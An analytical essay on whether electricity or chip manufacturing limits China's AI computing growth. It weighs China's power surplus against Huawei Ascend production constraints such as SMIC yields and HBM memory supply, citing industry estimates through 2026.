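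China has far more power than the United States. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. In 2024, China added 429 gigawatts and the United States added 51, according to the Weijin analysis. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that China's reserve margin (generating capacity beyond what it needs) has never dipped below 80 to 100 percent. American regional grids typically have about 15 percent.

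OpenAI calls this difference the "electron gap" and warns that it threatens America's lead. The argument is strongest if American companies can buy all the chips they want but lack the electricity to run them. Extra Nvidia chips would then sit in storage, while China could keep adding computing capacity as fast as it made chips, even inefficient ones. If Chinese chips needed 2.5 times as much power to do the same work, matching 10 gigawatts of American AI equipment would take 25 gigawatts, less than 2 percent of what China plans to add by 2030.

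American developers do face long waits. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. Morgan Stanley analysts, cited in Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, expect US data centres to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028. Local opposition is another obstacle. Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), on what would happen if America could not build data centres, reports that at least 21 large projects were cancelled between July and early November 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Texas has frozen grid connections for data centres, and the incoming governor of Georgia plans to halt new construction.

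So far, though, American companies have kept finding power. Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking lists about 1,037 megawatts of IT power at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, slightly more than at Colossus 2, and 824 megawatts at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts by 2028. Many developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, mostly from gas. SemiAnalysis tracks binding orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generating equipment, more than the whole shortfall Morgan Stanley estimates. But only about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity will be running this way by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis warns that delivering the rest carries substantial risk.

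On-site power can cost more than grid power, but AI companies can afford it. Doubling the industrial electricity rate would add $860 a year to the cost of an H100-equivalent whose chips cost $16,000. A December 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* presents the view that power is less of an American bottleneck than most people think, and the affordability of on-site power is one reason to take that view seriously.

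Even a national freeze on new data-centre projects would not stop American growth right away. In Huxiu's scenario, where every US project that has not broken ground is cancelled, total data-centre capacity still at least doubles, to 120 to 150 gigawatts around 2028, because projects under construction are finished. Effective computing, which includes gains from better chips and algorithms, grows about sixfold a year instead of 12- to 15-fold. By comparison, all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need only 2 to 3 gigawatts.

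Investment figures also suggest that power is not the main limit on AI. If it were, China should be building data centres faster than the United States. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He suggests that part of the gap may exist because state-backed data centres spare Chinese firms some of the expense. Reuters cites Bernstein analysts who found that China has also lagged in bringing computing capacity online, and interprets this as a sign that chip controls are still holding China back.

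In *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025), Trivium China is enthusiastic about cheap power but expects China's build-out to accelerate sharply only once the country solves its chip supply problems. It asks whether that will happen before the United States fixes its power bottlenecks.

### How much of the surplus is usable

China's capacity figures overstate the power that data centres can count on. Wind and solar made up nearly 48 percent of installed capacity by March 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues, and their output varies with the weather. If a power system had twice the capacity it needs, as Fishman describes, losing that 48 percent on a still night would leave barely enough to meet demand. Some wind farms are usually still generating, and batteries help, but the dependable reserve is much smaller than 80 to 100 percent.

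Fishman says China can run idle coal plants harder if AI demand outgrows renewable supply. The capacity and investment needed also look manageable. The State Grid Energy Research Institute, cited by Tian and Jiang, calculates that 800 billion kilowatt-hours of data-centre demand in 2030 would require another 120 gigawatts of reliable capacity and over 2 trillion yuan of investment. That demand forecast is high, since Zhao and colleagues cite a government-backed academy that expects 500 billion kilowatt-hours, up from 196 billion in 2025.

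Local grids are a tighter constraint. Computing already accounts for 26 percent of the electricity load in Datong, a northern coal city. A large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years, so developers in China can have to wait for grid connections too.

Another objection is that China does not fully use the data centres it has. ASPI reports that some western centres run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, against a government target of at least 60 percent. Local governments competed to build them, often far from customers, skilled workers and good fibre-optic links. Zhao and colleagues describe some centres reaching 80 percent immediately and others staying at 10 to 20 percent for years.

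Qingyang is a counterexample, since China Mobile told Chen that it had filled 85 percent of its racks there. A filled rack can still hold idle chips, so this does not fully rebut ASPI, but it shows that companies will move to a well-connected site with cheap power. Distance is also less of a problem for chatbots than ASPI suggests. Data takes about 8 milliseconds to travel between Qingyang and the Beijing region, while the limit in Huawei's main CloudMatrix test was 50 milliseconds per token.

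ASPI reads the electricity subsidies as further evidence of weak demand. The Financial Times account suggests a different reason, which is that companies were complaining about the cost of running domestic chips. Demand has also grown. Zhao and colleagues report that China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, more than a thousand times the level of early 2024.

Training is harder to move west. One executive told Zhao and colleagues that sending a training dataset across the country by network could take months, so companies sometimes transport the hard drives instead. Extra bandwidth can also cost more than the cheaper electricity saves.

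## How many Ascend chips China can make

To build an Ascend chip, Huawei needs two working logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a factory that can package them together. The scarcest of these limits how many chips it can make. In 2026 that is probably HBM, and the limit is far below the number of chips China could power.

### From wafer to working chip

SMIC prints logic dies on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Tiny defects land on every wafer, and a single one can ruin a die. If they land at random, then

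yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Large dies suffer most, because doubling the area squares the yield, so that 70 percent becomes 49 percent.

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, work. That implies about one defect for every 4 square centimetres. At that density, only 18 percent of the Ascend 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies.

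The table below shows each stage of production for both chips. It assumes that 80 percent of finished packages work, as Epoch AI does for earlier Ascends. A failed package also wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 140 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Finished chips per wafer (two dies each) | 6 | 20 |
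| H100-equivalents per wafer | 4 | 10 |

Each 950 is about a third slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise describes smaller dies and advanced packaging as China's way to achieve reasonable yields.

SMIC does not publish its yields. In 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of about 20 percent for chips from Cambricon, a Beijing company that also depends on SMIC.

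Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ as well. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and 80,000 in 2027. They thought Ascends would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a goal of increasing capacity fivefold in two years to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and that China was preparing three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips.

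At the yields in the table, 20,000 wafers a month would give Huawei 4.8 million Ascend 950s a year. With half as many wafers and a die yield of 20 percent, it would still get about 1.3 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million in 2026, so SMIC could probably supply the logic dies even under pessimistic assumptions.

SMIC may not have much to spare, though. Huawei's target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs for 2026 was expected to fall short of demand, even though the 950PR does not use scarce HBM. Tom's Hardware points to SMIC's poor yields and slow production. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes eight months to become a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that rate, most wafers that SMIC starts after April 2026 will become chips in 2027. McGuire is even more sceptical, suggesting that TSMC may have made nearly all the 910Bs and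 910Cs.

### Why memory runs out first

Much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 relied on foreign parts. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies for a company that was secretly buying them for Huawei, in violation of US export controls. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up these dies by mid-2026, but by then SMIC could make replacements.

The memory was harder to replace. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of US HBM controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese buyers stockpiled 13 million in all. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

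Some HBM still reached China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues described one route in which a design company had the stacks mounted beside a cheap logic die with solder that melts at a low temperature. The package could legally enter China, where buyers could remove the memory. In later trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which suggests that Beijing also saw memory as the tighter limit.

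China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has plenty of factory space but uses little of it for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that HBM took about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM quickly, because ordinary memory now earns more. A worldwide memory shortage lifted the company's operating margin to about 70 percent in early 2026, almost entirely on ordinary memory. The forecast assumes that government pressure will make CXMT give HBM higher priority.

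*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand but had not named the manufacturer.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It reaches the 2026 figure by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support.

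| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to 870,000, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

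Only 16 percent of these Ascends use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its expected capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte.

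Epoch AI estimates that once the stockpile is gone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11 percent. For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China will use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

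The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth. Huawei would ship 3.2 percent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone.

### Why the estimates differ

The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. A Bloomberg story in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The table compares these figures with the main independent estimates.

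| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | – |
| Huawei's plan, in Gulf News (910C only) | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only in 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | 1.2 million | Over 5 million |
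| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Estimates for 2026 differ mostly because of memory. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would have to rely on Chinese HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models at scale. But Huawei then built the 950PR around slower memory. Without the 950PRs and the 910Cs, Epoch AI's figure falls from 1.5 million chips to 320,000, close to the earlier forecast.

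Some figures also count dies, while others count chips. Huawei's plan for 2026 included up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascends, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. By March 2026 the plan had changed, and Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR alone, according to RTHK (2026).

The higher counts are hard to reconcile with Huawei's revenue. Tom's Hardware reports $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025 and a projected $12 billion in 2026. That works out to about $9,300 per chip for 805,000 chips in 2025 and $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI puts the price of the older 910B at around $16,000. Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, which could explain part of the difference, but the real totals may be lower than Epoch AI estimates.

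Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei's computing output falls relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 percent in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

### How much power the chips would need

If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, as in CloudMatrix 384, all 1.5 million Ascends would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, or 2.7 with cooling and other overhead. That is under 1 percent of the roughly 300 gigawatts of generating capacity China plans to add in an average year to 2030. Running all year, the chips and their overhead would use 24 billion kilowatt-hours, about 0.2 percent of what China generated in 2025.

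Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 30 million Ascend 910Cs, which would draw 45 gigawatts. The estimate rises to 48 gigawatts if based on the average efficiency at Huawei's Horinger campus, which includes some older 910Bs. With overhead, the 910Cs would use about 480 billion kilowatt-hours a year, close to what a government-backed academy expects all Chinese data centres to use in 2030.

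Connecting that much equipment in one year would strain local grids, but it would take less than a fifth of the new generating capacity. The chips are much further out of reach:

- 30 million is 20 times the number of Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.
- They would need about 240 million HBM stacks, more than 18 times the stockpile China built up before the controls.
- At the yields above, their logic dies would take all of SMIC's advanced capacity for about seven years, at the 2026 rate that Patel and colleagues expected.

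Using Ascend 950s would cut the last figure to about three years, but it would take 45 million of them.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

In 2026, Huawei could not make enough Ascend chips to meet Chinese demand, which suggests that electricity was not the main limit. If it had been, Chinese companies would have had chips they could not plug in, and Huawei would have struggled to sell more. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that no more 910Cs were available. In September, Huawei conceded that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

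China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the quoted price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), because HBM had become so expensive. At Qingyang's electricity price, the increase of $6,000 to $12,000 would buy roughly six to twelve years of electricity for the chip, assuming it draws 1.8 kilowatts plus overhead. The new price is also nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, which makes electricity an even smaller part of the cost of Huawei's computing.

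DeepSeek's plans show the same imbalance at a single site. The company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run models for users, not train them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At 1.8 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 290 megawatts, while the whole project is planned to have gigawatt-scale power. But 160,000 is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips.

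### Could China catch up faster?

The best reason to expect faster growth is that China's memory industry is expanding quickly. CXMT should have nearly as much wafer capacity as the American memory maker Micron by the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once it installs the equipment to convert its production lines. But Huawei still ends up far behind in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario, which already includes a huge expansion. As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of Huawei's chips matters more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese supplies. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

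Huawei could also build more chips with slower memory, like the 950PR. Epoch AI says that such chips suit fewer tasks and that Huawei's roadmap to 2029 does not include more of them. Better algorithms might reduce the need for fast memory, but they would also help Nvidia's customers.

In the longer term, chipmakers could stack logic dies, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens some of the wires between them, which saves energy. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip used 41 percent less power than its predecessor at equal performance, although it ran at a lower clock speed and voltage. Many of the tools for bonding dies fall outside US export controls, and China has a strong packaging industry.

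But stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. If Huawei paired dies without testing them first, about half of its two-layer stacks would work with dies the size of a Kirin phone chip, but fewer than 2 percent would work with dies of 800 square millimetres. Testing dies before bonding avoids some of that waste, but large, hot AI chips are also harder to align and cool. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

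SMIC can still improve its ordinary process. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a recent Kirin chip and found that SMIC's newest process packs transistors slightly more densely than TSMC's 6-nanometre process. They think the next version could match TSMC's 5-nanometre density, but with more processing steps, higher costs and less room for error.

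In September 2026, Huawei presented a faster roadmap that aims for a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations. Some of this gain comes from redesigning the chips for low-precision number formats, which gets more calculations out of the same silicon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for the new roadmap and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

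Counting only Huawei understates China's total. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its advanced processes to another manufacturer, Hua Hong, on government orders. TrendForce reports that several Huawei-linked factories are preparing to make advanced chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at about 80 percent, so including its rivals would raise the 2026 total to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. But these companies compete with Huawei for manufacturing capacity and memory. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that a shortage of SMIC capacity could hold Cambricon back, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

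Power would become more important if production grew as fast as in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario. At Horinger's efficiency, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would need 30 to 45 gigawatts, including overhead, though more efficient chips would need less. That is 10 to 15 percent of the capacity China plans to add in an average year. At that output, China's ability to build power plants quickly would help it put the chips to use.
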